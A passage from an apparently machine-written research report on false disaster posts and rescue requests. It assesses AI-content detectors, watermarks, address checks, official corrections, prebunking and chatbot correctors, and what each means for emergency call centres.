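Retraining the last step of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its AUROC to 0.817. It then caught 28.1% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of human ones. To check whether it had learned to recognise AI writing, the researchers built a cruder classifier that used only seven surface features, such as a post's length and whether it contained a hashtag. At telling original posts from the plain AI-written ones, the crude classifier scored 0.784 and the retrained detector 0.733. The strongest clue was a stray "RT", the old sign for a retweet, which the researchers' data cleaning had left in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones. When they removed such clues and retrained the detector, its score on this task fell to 0.594. Its score across all four versions fell less, to 0.735, so some real difference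 may remain.

All the AI posts in the study came from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and detectors might do better or worse against others. The models that acted as judges were also small, and larger ones might detect more. The posts averaged 13 to 17 words, and a longer plea would give a detector more text to analyse. Qwen2.5-7B based its posts on the facts in real posts, so the results don't measure how well detectors can tell true reports from false ones.

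### What such a filter would have done at Noto

After the Noto earthquake, Japanese researchers judged 104 of 1,091 rescue requests on X to be false. The table applies the recall and false-alarm rates from *CrisisFake* to these requests. The assumption, contrary to the evidence, is that AI wrote all 104 false requests and that the other 987 were genuine and written by people.

| Detector | False requests caught, of 104 | Genuine requests flagged, of 987 |
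|---|---|---|
| Best of the fourteen set-ups | 4 | 54 |
| OSM-Det | 11 | 66 |
| OSM-Det, retrained | 29 | 17 |

The best of the fourteen detectors would have flagged 58 requests. Picking 58 at random would have caught five or six false ones, slightly more than the detector. These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work, because many of the suspicious posts at Noto were copies that could be made without AI.

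If a service deleted flagged posts, nobody would read the pleas of the 54 genuine writers. The retrained detector is less harmful, but more than a third of the requests it flagged (17 of 46) would still be genuine. When crews are free, a service should act on a report that has even a small chance of being true, so a flag of this quality can't justify ignoring one. When every crew is busy, the flag might justify moving a plea down the queue, but it is a poor reason to delay help because the detector relies on features such as a stray "RT".

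Light corrections appear unlikely to get a genuine report flagged, since proofreading barely changed the detectors' scores. Translation is riskier, because a survivor who gives a chatbot the facts in one language and posts its answer in another has done nearly what the researchers did to create their AI posts. A more accurate detector would therefore flag more of these survivors' posts.

### Pictures, video and voices

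Software does better on pictures. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It compared the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted, on which guessing scores 50%. The best detector, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 79%. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the photographs.

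Ten specialised detectors, which look for visual traces of AI, averaged 58%. One of them had averaged 95% on eight older tests but scored 61% on this one. General-purpose models did better, partly because they used clues from outside the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 12 of the posts to remove both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, the share of fakes that these models caught fell by about 45 percentage points. One of the models, Kimi, correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. Nobody has published that kind of fact in the first hours of a disaster.

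Small edits are particularly hard to detect. For 17 of 20 pairs of a genuine photograph and an edited copy, most detectors accepted both as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors judged both versions correctly.

Detectors also get worse as image generators improve. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on AI-generated images posted on X between 2023 and 2025, and all six caught fewer of the newer ones. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 75% of the images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025. This supports the scale view, although the researchers did not retrain the detectors on newer images, which a company selling a detector might do.

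Software has more trouble detecting AI-generated disaster video than AI-generated still pictures. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues had nine video generators continue the scene from the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of disasters, wars and other public events. Seven specialised detectors had an average AUROC between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had a balanced accuracy of about 63%.

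Ordinary sharing makes detection harder. Liang and colleagues also processed a sample of their clips to imitate the effects of passing between platforms, such as compression and a smaller picture. Detectors that other researchers had trained specially for AI video caught an average of 46% of the generated clips before this processing and 1.4% after it. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes the same problem for pictures, where each repost can weaken the traces that detectors use. Checking the earliest copy online tends to give a more reliable answer, but upload times are not always accurate enough to identify it. A control room is likely to receive a copy that several people have already forwarded.

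People do little better than software. In Liang and colleagues' study, twenty reviewers recognised the generated clips in 60% of their judgements and mistook real crisis footage for generated footage in 23%. Mistaking real footage for generated footage may be the more dangerous error for a rescue service, because people may ignore a genuine video of a collapsed building.

Other experiments gave similar results:

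- **Pictures.** Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people a set of pictures chosen to be difficult, and they judged 54% correctly.
- **Video of people speaking.** In the experiment by Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, people caught 52.6% of AI clips in which one person speaks to a camera, gives a statement or sits for an interview. They recognised 76% of the real ones. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds.
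- **Scenery.** Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers judged 60% of clips correctly overall but only 43% of those that a model had generated from text alone. Viewers often mistook real footage of natural environments for AI, which is a bad sign for genuine videos of floods and fires.

These experiments probably understate what a dispatcher could do, because the viewers didn't know who had sent a clip, where it came from or what other reports described.

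Call-takers often have only the voice to judge by. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60% of the time. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, people might do better with the voice of a partner or close friend, but call-takers are nearly always listening to strangers.

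*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that ordinary compression, such as MP3, makes voice detectors moderately worse, and that neural codecs, which use AI to compress and rebuild speech, make them much worse. The most fragile detectors had learned to treat traces of a neural codec as a sign of a fake. If phone networks adopted neural codecs, these detectors might flag genuine callers. None of these studies tested real emergency calls, with their background noise, shouting and bad connections.

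### Watermarks and signed records

Companies that make AI models can mark content when they generate it, so that people don't have to guess its origin later. One kind of mark is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content. For example, a text model can slightly favour certain words, and software that knows the pattern can look for it. Another is a signed provenance record, a note attached to a file, recording which camera or program made the file and when. The digital signature lets software check whether anyone has changed the note.

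Both methods depend on the company or program that makes the file, so they can't identify a file from a tool that adds no mark. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users judge together whether media are real, points out that these systems need wide adoption and that sharing on social media can strip the attached data. Editing and paraphrasing can weaken a watermark in text, and a 15-word plea has few words to carry one.

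A mark is therefore good evidence of how content was made, but a missing mark means little. A service that rejected every photograph without a signed record would probably reject most pictures from victims' phones. A watermark also doesn't show that a report is false, since a truthful plea translated by AI would carry one too.

Signed records might be more useful against old footage than against AI. Most misleading pictures and videos on X are real but falsely described, and if a signed record survived sharing, it would show that a "new" tsunami video dated from 2011. Public agencies could also sign their own videos, which would help newsrooms check a supposed police press conference. Neither use would help a dispatcher decide whether to believe a typed plea for help.

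### Checking the claim instead of its author

Checking the claim itself works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote it. The fastest check is to look up the address. The best-known false plea after the Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026 gave an address that did not exist, as did some of the pleas after Noto. Software can compare an address with an official register almost instantly, without any news from the disaster area. But frightened people make typing mistakes and registers have gaps, so a failed check is a reason to contact the writer rather than delete the plea. The check also misses false pleas that give a real address, as the Wajima man's post did.

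Grouping duplicates is nearly as fast. The 3,938 copied posts that researchers found after Noto contained only 54 different texts, so staff could have assessed 54 items. AI makes it easy to word every copy differently, but staff can still group reports by address, because that is where a crew would go. Grouping by address would have cut the list of Hurricane Harvey pleas with full addresses by more than a third. Staff should count each group as one report, however many posts it contains.

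Corroboration means looking for independent evidence, such as a neighbour who can see the house, a river gauge or an earlier call from the same street. *CrisisFake* recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including an account's history, signs that accounts are acting together, and whether the place and time make sense. This advice is sound, but corroboration works better for confirming a report than for rejecting one, because a genuine emergency may have no other witnesses.

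Phoning or messaging the writer is probably the best single check, but it is slow. At three minutes each, contacting the writers of all 1,091 Noto requests would have taken about 55 hours of staff time, and the system that found them covered only a tenth of the posts on X. If the requests had repeated addresses as often as those after Harvey did, grouping them by address would have cut this to about 34 hours. Staff would have to save direct contact for pleas that had failed a quick check or were about to be assigned a scarce boat. Some attempts would fail because phone networks were damaged, so an unanswered message is not evidence of a hoax.

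Under the capacity view, any of these checks is worthwhile only if it takes less time than handling the report. Address checks and grouping easily meet this standard. AI-text detectors are also fast, but staff would have to recheck nearly every report the detectors flagged. Direct contact is worthwhile when it saves a long trip, but not when the crew is nearby.

Services also have to decide which false claims deserve an answer. In September 2026, Yao and colleagues published a system for this. Its first stage is the method they used on Reddit posts, in which GPT-5.1 checks claims against the web. Three people checked a sample of 600 claims that the system had called false, and by majority vote they agreed on 98% of the hurricane claims and 99% of the wildfire claims. The team ran the system only on posts that earlier researchers had labelled as false information. In a live stream, where most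 posts are true, it would have many more chances to call a true claim false. The team also did not measure how many false claims it missed.

The second stage rates each claim as high or low on believability and on harm. A false story that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World is believable but does little harm. A claim that the hurricane had exposed trafficking tunnels under the park could do harm, but few people would believe it. The false claim that survivors would have to repay $750 in federal aid is believable and could stop people from applying, so it scores high on both.

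Given some examples of human ratings, GPT-5.1 matched the majority of three human raters on believability for 91% of claims and on harm for 72%. It put 67% of claims in the same category as the majority, out of four, compared with 54% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Harm is hard for people to judge too. All three raters gave the same harm rating to 82% of the hurricane claims and 76% of the wildfire claims. Their harm ratings were predictions, and nobody has compared them with the harm the claims caused.

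This system suits press officers better than dispatchers. A plea from a trapped family would rank high on both scales whether it was false or genuine, so the ranking cannot separate the two. The first stage also needs published evidence, which is scarce in the first hours after an earthquake. By the second day, when officials have published casualty figures, road closures and shelter lists, the system could help a small team choose which of several hundred false claims to answer first.

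## Which corrections work, and whether they arrive in time

A correction helps an emergency service only if people see it before they call, travel or send a crew. Researchers have mostly measured outcomes such as whether people still believe a claim after reading a correction, or how often they share it. No published study appears to have measured how many emergency calls or hospital visits a correction prevented. The next best approach is to compare when corrections appeared with when people acted.

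### Official corrections in real emergencies

The toxic-rain rumour of 2011 is the clearest sign that an official correction can work. It persisted after a user's early correction but collapsed after Urayasu's city hall denied it, so the source of a correction may matter as much as its speed. However, *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* points out that this evidence comes from a single rumour, and people may have been losing interest by the next afternoon anyway. The survey also describes work on the 2011 riots in England, where Twitter users corrected false rumours but were sometimes slow to do so.

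Official denials have come anywhere from a week before a rumour's peak to most of a day after its start.

| Event | When the denial came | What had happened by then, or happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| False report of an attack on the White House, 2013 | Within minutes | The report had already gone viral |
| Hawaii's missile alert, 2018 | 13 minutes later on social media, 38 minutes later on phones | About half of Hawaii County's calls about the alert had come in |
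| Toxic rain, Japan, 2011 | About 21 hours later | The rumour had grown through the first evening |
| "Stay at home on 6 November", Japan, 2026 | A week before | A video about it drew over 987,000 views |

The White House report came from the Associated Press's own Twitter account, which someone had hacked. The research survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes a reconstruction by a team led by Zhao, in which the rumour was already viral two seconds after an AP employee first denied it and two minutes before the agency's official denial. Few organisations could have answered faster, since AP only had to check its own account. A fire service that wants to deny a report of a trapped family may first have to send someone to the house.

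More encouragingly, the same analysis found that within 60 seconds of the hacked post, a noticeable number of people were asking whether it was true. An agency cannot check a claim in a minute, but it could use a burst of such questions to choose which claim to check first.

The Japanese rumour of autumn 2026 shows that an early and clear denial can also fail. The government planned to launch a new disaster management agency on 2 November and to mark the day with an "emergency request" that households store at least three days' supplies. On 29 October the disaster minister, Goshi Hosono, wrote on X that the request was meant to improve preparation and was not based on any prediction of an earthquake or other disaster, according to J-CAST News. People were still linking it to a third world war or an attack by AI, and on 31 October the cabinet's public relations secretary posted a further denial.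 On 5 November, a video about posts telling people not to go out the next day spread on X. It had more than 987,000 views by 9 November, when the Japan Fact-check Center published its verdict (根津 (2026), in *11月6日はXデー?備蓄の呼びかけは前触れ?*). The verdict came three days after the supposed day of disaster, which had passed without one.

Users had reposted the video just over 300 times, about once for every 3,000 views, so most viewers probably saw it because X's ranking system showed it to them. Its caption was a question about why the posts were causing a stir, so it repeated the claim while appearing only to discuss it. Some viewers asked what was going to happen the next day, and others wanted the people behind such posts arrested. Nobody has reported calls to emergency services about it. The case also shows that an official message can start a rumour, since "emergency request" was an alarming name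 for advice to keep three days of food at home.

During the search for the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013, posts naming a missing student as a suspect faded within a few hours of the FBI naming the real suspects. The FBI gave people the answer they wanted, which may have worked better than only saying the student was innocent. Emergency services can sometimes do the same. If a rumour spreads that a dam has burst, they can report that the dam is holding and the water is two metres below the top, which answers the question that made people listen to the rumour.

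*Know it to Defeat it* (2021), the broadest study of correction in a real crisis, covers health rumours on Chinese social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. It finds that debunking reduced the spread of rumours overall, although news media posts that answered a rumour could increase discussion of it in the short term. Rumours that frightened people generally spread further than rumours that gave them hope, and the same may also be true in disasters. The study measured posts, and more discussion is not always harmful because some of it may come from people checking the rumour, but people who check by phone add to the load on call centres.

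### How much a late correction can prevent

Community Notes, X's system of crowd-written corrections, is the best-known attempt to correct false posts where they appear. Volunteers write and rate notes, and X shows a note publicly once raters who usually disagree find it helpful, which takes time. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Beaty cites research that such notes reduce the sharing of misinformation, but that crowd-written corrections often arrive after a post has peaked.

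A simple calculation shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. Suppose a post gets half of its views in the first H hours, half of the rest in the next H hours, and so on. After t hours, the share of views still to come is 2^(−t/H). A note that appears then and cuts the remaining views by a fraction c prevents c × 2^(−t/H) of the total. The table uses an assumed c of 0.5 and compares an H of two hours, roughly the figure Beaty gives for viral posts, with an H of 12 hours, for a rumour that lasts longer.

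| Note appears after | Views prevented if H is 2 hours | Views prevented if H is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 42% | 49% |
| 1 hour | 35% | 47% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 45% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 35% |
| 21 hours | Less than 0.1% | 15% |

For a short-lived post, the speed of a note matters more than its quality. A note that stopped all further views after six hours would prevent 12.5% of the total, while one that only halved them after two hours would prevent 25%. For a longer-lived rumour, a delay of a few hours reduces the benefit much less. Real posts do not fade this smoothly. Some, like the toxic-rain rumour, grow for hours first, and a correction during that growth would prevent more views than the table suggests.

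The scale view is therefore right that most corrections miss the first wave of a typical viral post. But emergency services only need to reach the few local people who are about to call, and the dispatcher, who can act on a correction that no member of the public has seen. For example, a note that arrives six hours late can still stop a dispatcher from sending a second boat to the same empty house.

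Beaty also proposes that, once somebody has verified that a post is false, platforms notify the accounts that have already seen it. This would help people who read the post before it had a note and never came back to it. However, X would have to decide that the post was false, and most users it notified about a false plea in Kumamoto would live far from there.

### Why corrections leave traces

A false claim goes on shaping how people reason after they have read, and even accepted, a retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a review of this research, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, report that professional fact-checks and platform warning labels reduce belief in false stories, but often only modestly. Detailed corrections rarely remove the effect completely. They work better when they offer another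 explanation to replace the false one, which fits what happened in Boston.

People also find a claim easier to take in when they have met it before, and they tend to mistake that ease for truth, even on subjects they know well. A correction that repeats a rumour could therefore make it more familiar. Fact-checks still help on balance, and the evidence Rani and colleagues review suggests that officials should issue them, but name the false claim only once and spend the rest of the message on the facts.

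Pictures need the same care. In experiments, adding a photograph to a statement made people more likely to believe it, even when the photograph was no evidence for it. An agency that posts an AI-generated picture of a burning school to correct a rumour may therefore make the rumour more believable, even with the word "FAKE" across the picture.

Retractions and reminders can backfire, particularly when people are distracted or have too much to think about. Someone carrying children upstairs from rising water is more distracted than most volunteers in online experiments, so the experiments may overstate how well corrections work in the worst-hit area. They are probably a better guide to how corrections affect worried relatives elsewhere, who have time to read and also make many of the calls.

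### Warning people beforehand

Prebunking means warning people about a type of false claim before they see it. An agency can do this months before a flood, which avoids the delay of correcting a rumour after it appears. Psychologists also call it inoculation, because people learn to recognise the trick from a weakened example.

The figures that emergency agencies are most likely to hear come from an article for disaster communicators published by the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience. It states that passive prebunking, such as posts, videos and media advisories, cut belief in and sharing of false claims about climate change by 33%, while active methods, such as workshops or games in which people practise spotting deception, cut them by 75%. The article takes both figures from a review of inoculation research by Traberg and colleagues (2022). People have time to think about climate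 change and have settled opinions on it, so neither figure applies directly to someone deciding whether to phone about a family stranded on a roof.

Rani and colleagues add that prebunking requires knowing the trick in advance and often transfers poorly from one subject to another. Inoculation researchers have generally found that the protection weakens over weeks or months unless people get a reminder. Both problems are partly solved in disasters, because the same rumours recur. Agencies in Japan know that the next big earthquake will probably be followed by old tsunami videos, claims that the earthquake was artificial and perhaps a rumour about an escaped lion. They can remind people each year before the typhoon season, but they can't time reminders to earthquakes in the same way.

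Japan's communications ministry bases its approach on this pattern. Its briefing paper of July 2026 recommends telling people in the first 24 hours that many unverifiable posts are circulating, warning them over the rest of the first week about predictions of another earthquake, and then addressing rumours about relief and shelters. For disasters that agencies can foresee, such as floods, it recommends warning people beforehand. In February 2026 the ministry also released a game that teaches people how to handle posts after a disaster, which is an active method in the Australian article's terms. The game takes between two and 30 minutes. The briefing paper reports no measurements of whether players behave differently.

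The earthquake in Kumamoto on 28 July 2026 tested the first of these steps. The ministry set up its emergency headquarters at 16:29, two minutes after the shock. By 18:20, according to its status report, it had warned the public on its social media accounts and asked Google, LY Corporation (which runs LINE and Yahoo Japan), Meta, X and TikTok to act against baseless posts under their own rules. ケータイ Watch's *総務省、SNS上のデマに注意喚起* (2026), a report on a mobile phone news site, repeated the warning at 18:39.

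Few governments could act faster, and the warning came about three hours before the post on X that blamed human action for the earthquake. That post still drew more than two million views in two days, and the false plea from someone claiming to be buried alive also spread that night. The warning may have stopped some people from sharing these posts or from phoning, but nobody can say how far the posts would have spread without it. The warning was general, so the public had to work out which posts were false. It also could not reach everyone it was meant for. The same report lists 41 mobile phone base stations out of action, with gaps in coverage in parts of Yatsushiro and Hitoyoshi.

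A specific, permanent answer might do more against a recurring rumour. The Seismological Society of Japan explains on its website that an artificial earthquake would need a hole 10 kilometres deep, which is not realistic, according to Jiji Press. Such a page needs no work during a disaster, and people can link to it when a relative repeats the rumour. No one can write an answer to a false plea for help in advance, because a service must first check the address.

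### The cost of teaching people to doubt

Japanese viewers seem to have become more sceptical. A study for a ministry panel examined 1,800 YouTube comments posted after earthquakes. Comments that doubted a video or suggested it might be false were 1.7 times as common after recent earthquakes as after three between 2016 and 2019, according to 日本時事新聞's *地震後の投稿に「本物？」と疑うコメント1.7倍* (2026). They made up 3.89% of comments in the earlier period, so the recent share was about 6.6%. The increase could reflect public education, years of news about deepfakes or more fake videos. The figures do not show whether the doubters were right.

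A warning that makes people doubt every request for help can also stop genuine ones from reaching rescuers. Suppose a general warning after the Noto earthquake had made everyone who read a request for help half as likely to pass it to the authorities. Based on the Japanese researchers' count, it would have kept 52 of the 104 false requests from reaching a call centre, along with about 494 possibly genuine ones. The loss would be smaller in practice, because many of the people who wrote genuine requests would have reached help in other ways. The comparison still favours warnings that tell people what to check, such as whether the address exists, over warnings that tell them to trust nothing.

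Beaty proposes a crisis mode in which platforms limit how fast posts with disaster keywords spread in the affected region, and make users click through a notice before they repost unverified material. These measures would also slow true pleas for help, nearly all of which are unverified in the first hours. They seem safer for videos and predictions than for posts that give an address and ask for help.

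### Chatbots as correctors

Chatbots could answer each person's doubts at any hour, in any language, without occupying a call-taker. The best evidence that they can change minds concerns conspiracy theories. Rani and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and an AI model replied to their reasons. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without giving evidence, so the facts seem to have persuaded people.

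Rani and colleagues then tested whether such conversations teach people to judge for themselves. Over a month, 67 people rated pairs of headlines and pictures as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and rated other pairs without help. Accuracy was 21% higher on average with the chatbot. Without it, accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because participants got worse at recognising fakes. They may have come to rely on the chatbot, though the study was small.

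The setup also favoured the chatbot. The researchers removed the six of 55 items that the system misclassified, so participants discussed only items it had initially got right. In ordinary use, an error rate of about 11% would sometimes have misled people. The chatbot could also search the web for the news stories it discussed, whereas a search in the first hour of a flood finds little.

Evidence from disasters themselves is mostly descriptive. Nadejda Komendantova and Dmitry Erokhin of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria reviewed case studies and earlier literature on AI tools that find and track false claims, but did not run an experiment. They concluded that these tools can play a vital role, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*. The article also describes Clara, a Red Cross chatbot that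 gave people information on shelters, financial help and emergency services during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Giving such information is a narrower task than persuading people that a rumour is false, and the chatbot can take its answers from the organisation's own records. It is also more likely to replace a phone call, because people ring to ask where the shelter is.

Joseph Uscinski, who studies conspiracy theories at the University of Miami, doubts that persuasion will work well in an emergency. He told Inside Climate News that anxious people may be hard to convince and may lack the time or means to use a chatbot. He still thinks the idea is worth trying.

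Officials also use AI to write to the public. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most American emergency management agencies bar their staff from using generative AI, but that experts believe its use is already widespread. AI appeals to emergency managers because they often write in jargon and leave out things they assume people know. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate AI-made graphic of where dangerous winds might hit. A meteorologist raised it with Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama.

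An error like that from an agency does more harm than one in a stranger's post, because the agency's next correction will work only if people still trust it. A safer use of AI is to have it rewrite a message in plain language or translate it, with a person checking the result against the facts before it goes out.

### Rumour pages, prefectures and platforms

FEMA, the American disaster agency, runs web pages that list current rumours beside the facts. Beaty considers them a good start and wants such pages to be permanent, signed and easy to share. The format suits claims that last for days, such as the false claim that hurricane survivors would have to repay federal aid. People deciding whether to apply have time to look it up. A false plea for rescue may have stopped circulating before anyone adds it to a list, and someone worried about a trapped family is unlikely to open a government web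 page first. Reporters, call-takers and chatbots may be the more important readers, because each can pass the answer on to many people.

Tottori Prefecture in western Japan set up a team that searches social media for fast-spreading rumours. The team checks them against the prefecture's records, asks the people concerned or visits the place, then publishes reassurance or a warning. The prefecture says false information fell sharply after it did similar work during the pandemic, but it does not compare its results with those of places that did nothing. After a January earthquake in neighbouring Shimane, the team found several posts that appeared to come from a video-generating app. Tottori has since asked the national government to extend the law that speeds up the removal of harmful posts to cover false claims about disasters.

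The team ignores claims that are not yet spreading, which saves effort but means it will usually start after the first wave of posts. Its checks also take staff whom a badly damaged prefecture cannot spare. Prefectures have therefore begun to cooperate. In September 2026, prefectural administrations joined forces against false posts after disasters, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Präfekturen schließen sich im Kampf gegen Falschmeldungen nach Katastrophen zusammen*. Officials in an undamaged prefecture can read posts while their colleagues in the damaged one run shelters. They cannot check in person, so the local fire service would still have to confirm the most important pleas for help.

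The national government has budgeted 135 million yen for its own project in the 2026 financial year. According to a government summary, the Defence Ministry will work with a private company to monitor and analyse false information and share the results with other agencies. The Cabinet Office will track earthquake predictions that have no scientific basis, and the Consumer Affairs Agency will develop lessons. The summary lists false rescue requests among the problems, but none of the three parts deals specifically with them.

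Platforms hold the fastest tools, and governments mostly have to ask them to act. After Noto, the companies reported to the ministry what they had done:

- LY Corporation increased its monitoring and deleted clear falsehoods.
- X labelled unrelated posts as spam and suspended accounts that used QR codes to make suspicious appeals for aid.
- Meta handled posts that users had reported and shared information through a disaster page on Facebook.
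- Google monitored YouTube intensively for a period and made reliable information easier to find.

The briefing paper's summary doesn't give the number of posts or the response times, so it doesn't show whether any of this happened within the hours that matter. The ministry made similar requests after two earthquakes in June 2026, a month before Kumamoto. It has also considered requiring platforms to display reliable information first. Some platforms already do this in disasters, but a working group found it hard to write one standard for which sources count as reliable and how prominent they should be. A rule covering only information from the fire service, the weather agency and the local authority would avoid much of that difficulty.

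The European Union has gone further in law. Its Digital Services Act has a crisis mechanism that lets the European Commission require the largest platforms to adapt their recommendation systems, promote official information and cooperate with trusted organisations that report harmful posts. It applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health across the EU or a significant part of it. A pandemic or a war could meet that test, but a flood in one valley almost certainly would not. The Commission also needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators, which is unlikely to come within two hours. For most disasters, arrangements that platforms and emergency services agree beforehand will matter more than the Commission's powers.

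### When a correction brings calls

Hawaii's missile alert is the only false alarm with published call counts for the hours around its correction. Hawaii County's dispatchers took 550 calls about the alert in the 38 minutes before phones received the correction, or more than 14 a minute. If phones had received the correction 25 minutes earlier, when the denial appeared on social media, and calls had then stopped, the county would have avoided about 360 calls. That is about ten hours of calls at the rate in the hour before the alert.

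Slightly more calls came after the correction than before it. Some callers had probably been trying to get through for a while or had not yet seen the correction, while others called because of it. An agency that tells a million people about a mistake should expect some of them to call, and 911 may be the only number they know.

Corrections can also introduce a rumour to people who never heard it. Urayasu city hall's denial got far more retweets than any version of the toxic-rain rumour, so it surely reached many people who had not heard the rumour. A correction's effect on a call centre depends on when it goes out. Suppose a rumour would bring 120 calls, half of them in the first two hours, half of the rest in the next two, and so on. A correction on regional television and radio stops every further call about the rumour, but 300,000 people hear it and 1 in 10,000 of them rings to ask about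 it, which adds 30 calls. The correction therefore reduces the total number of calls only if it airs within the first four hours, while more than 30 calls are still to come.

| Correction broadcast after | Rumour calls prevented | Calls the correction causes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 | 30 | 30 fewer calls |
| 4 hours | 30 | 30 | No change |
| 6 hours | 15 | 30 | 15 more calls |

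These numbers are hypothetical, and a correction has other benefits, such as calming people who would not have called. Still, a service with a full call queue should think before it broadcasts an answer to a rumour that is already fading. It could instead reply under the original post, brief its call-takers, or send the answer only to the district where the rumour spread. If a claim puts lives at risk, such as a false all-clear in a flood, the service should broadcast a correction even if doing so brings in more calls.

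### What a correction should contain

Research on belief and the experience of call centres both suggest that a useful correction names the false claim once, gives the truth in its place, and tells people what to do and when not to call. After the invented flood rescue, for example, the fire service might write: "Rescuers searched the house on Mill Lane at 11.40 tonight. It is empty and the owners are safe. Please stop sharing the post, and do not ring the emergency number about it. Ring if you are in danger, or if someone in danger has contacted you."

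The last sentence matters because people far away make many genuine reports, as relatives did during the Kerr County flood. An instruction to report only what you can see yourself would exclude those callers. A correction should also say when the crew looked, and the service should not treat it as permanent, because someone may need rescuing from the same house the next morning.

Before publishing a denial, the service should try to reach whoever wrote the plea. An empty house may mean that the writer mistyped the house number, and a public denial would then discourage neighbours from reporting the right one. If the service cannot reach the writer, "we searched and found nobody" is more accurate than "this report was a hoax". The same wording works for a plea that was true yesterday and that strangers are still reposting.

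The correction should direct people with other questions elsewhere, such as to an information line or a web page, provided that someone is answering. It should reach call-takers before it reaches the public, so that call-takers can close a call about Mill Lane in ten seconds instead of three minutes. Over 30 such calls, that saves 85 minutes of staff time, even if the correction changes nobody's mind.

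Services could find out fairly cheaply whether corrections reduce calls. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), a study of rumours on Twitter, compared support for and denial of each rumour before and after the post that settled it. A call centre could do the same with calls if staff tagged each one that mentioned the rumour and recorded when each correction went out. A fall in calls after a correction would not prove that the correction caused it, because calls fade anyway. For a better test, an agency able to target corrections by district could send them to some districts 15 minutes before others and compare the queues, at least for rumours where a short delay would put nobody in danger.
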